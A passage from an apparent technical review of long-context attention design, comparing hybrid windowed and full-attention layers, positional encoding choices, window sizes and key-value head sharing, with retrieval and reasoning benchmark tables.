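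Liu and colleagues removed the rotary positions from the full layers and kept them in the windowed layers, using models with 376 million to 1 billion parameters and a training length of 4,000. This improved performance both within and beyond the training length. They also scaled up the attention scores in the layers without positions as the text grew, to keep attention concentrated.

Without such scaling, full attention becomes diluted even if all the angles are familiar. Hu and colleagues trained models that rotate only the fast pairs of dimensions. The table shows how often three of these models found a single hidden fact after training on 8,000 tokens. Two of the three divide the text into blocks and attend in detail only to a few selected ones.

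| Attention | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected blocks (NSA) | 89% | 61% | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| Selected blocks (HiLS) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, the entropy of the full-attention model's attention weights changed by 2.6 on average, compared with 0.3 for NSA and 0.2 for HiLS. Scaling the queries with the logarithm of the text length halved the change in the full-attention model and recovered some of its retrieval ability. But concentrated attention is not enough, because a layer that can access the whole text must also select the right part of it. NSA also fails on longer texts, where it ranked a block with the needed fact first much less often, while HiLS's ranking barely changed.

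### Window size and the ratio of layers

Early mixed models had wide windows. *RATTENTION* (2025) cites Gemma 2, with a window of 4,096 and a training length of 8,192, as a cautious choice that saves little on short texts. RATTENTION added linear attention to the windowed layers to carry information from outside the window, and matched full attention with a window of 512.

Xiaomi found that an even narrower window could work better. It trained three versions of its 32-billion-parameter test model at 8,192 tokens and then at 32,768. All the mixed versions in the table use learned sinks.

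| Attention | RULER, 32,000 tokens | NoLiMa | MRCR | GSM-Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 89.4 | 49.7 | 32.5 | 12.3 |
| Mixed, window of 128 | 89.4 | 51.2 | 34.4 | 17.3 |
| Mixed, window of 512 | 84.7 | 38.5 | 19.6 | 17.2 |

NoLiMa and MRCR test retrieval, and GSM-Infinite tests mathematical reasoning over long inputs. Xiaomi proposes that a very short window forces the full-attention layers to learn all the long-range dependencies, while a 512-token window lets the windowed layers take over some of them and handle them badly. This would explain why widening the window helped in *INTRA*, where there were no full-attention layers. It remains a hypothesis, and Xiaomi cautions that the result may depend on its model size, data and training procedure.

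The best window may also depend on whether the model gets long-text training. Liu and colleagues found that shorter windows did better when they tested models beyond the training length without further training. When they continued training on 32,000-token sequences, enlarging the window helped. After this training, the mixed models with linear attention also overtook those with short windows.

Adding more full attention does not always help. Liu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention within each layer and varied the share of heads without positional encoding. Three rotary heads for every head without positional encoding worked best in most cases, and a larger share weakened extrapolation. The placement of global attention also matters. In *INTRA*, concentrating it in four layers gave a retrieval score of 0.923, compared with 0.130 when a similar total amount was spread across 16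 layers.

How much windowed layers reduce performance also depends on other parts of the architecture. Many models save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. Bertsch and colleagues gave three of every four layers a window of 4,096. This lowered the HELMET score by 1.1 points in a model without shared keys and values, but by 9 points on average in models with them. InfiX AI's results are consistent with this. Replacing three quarters of the full layers with windowed ones lowered its average benchmark score from 30.3 to 29.1, even with learned sinks. In a second set of runs, InfiX AI doubled the number of key-value heads in the windowed layers and made those layers' heads larger. The mixed model then scored 36.5, compared with 35.6 for full attention. InfiX AI ran these comparisons only on short benchmarks, so it is not yet known whether the extra heads would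 also prevent the nine-point loss on long texts.
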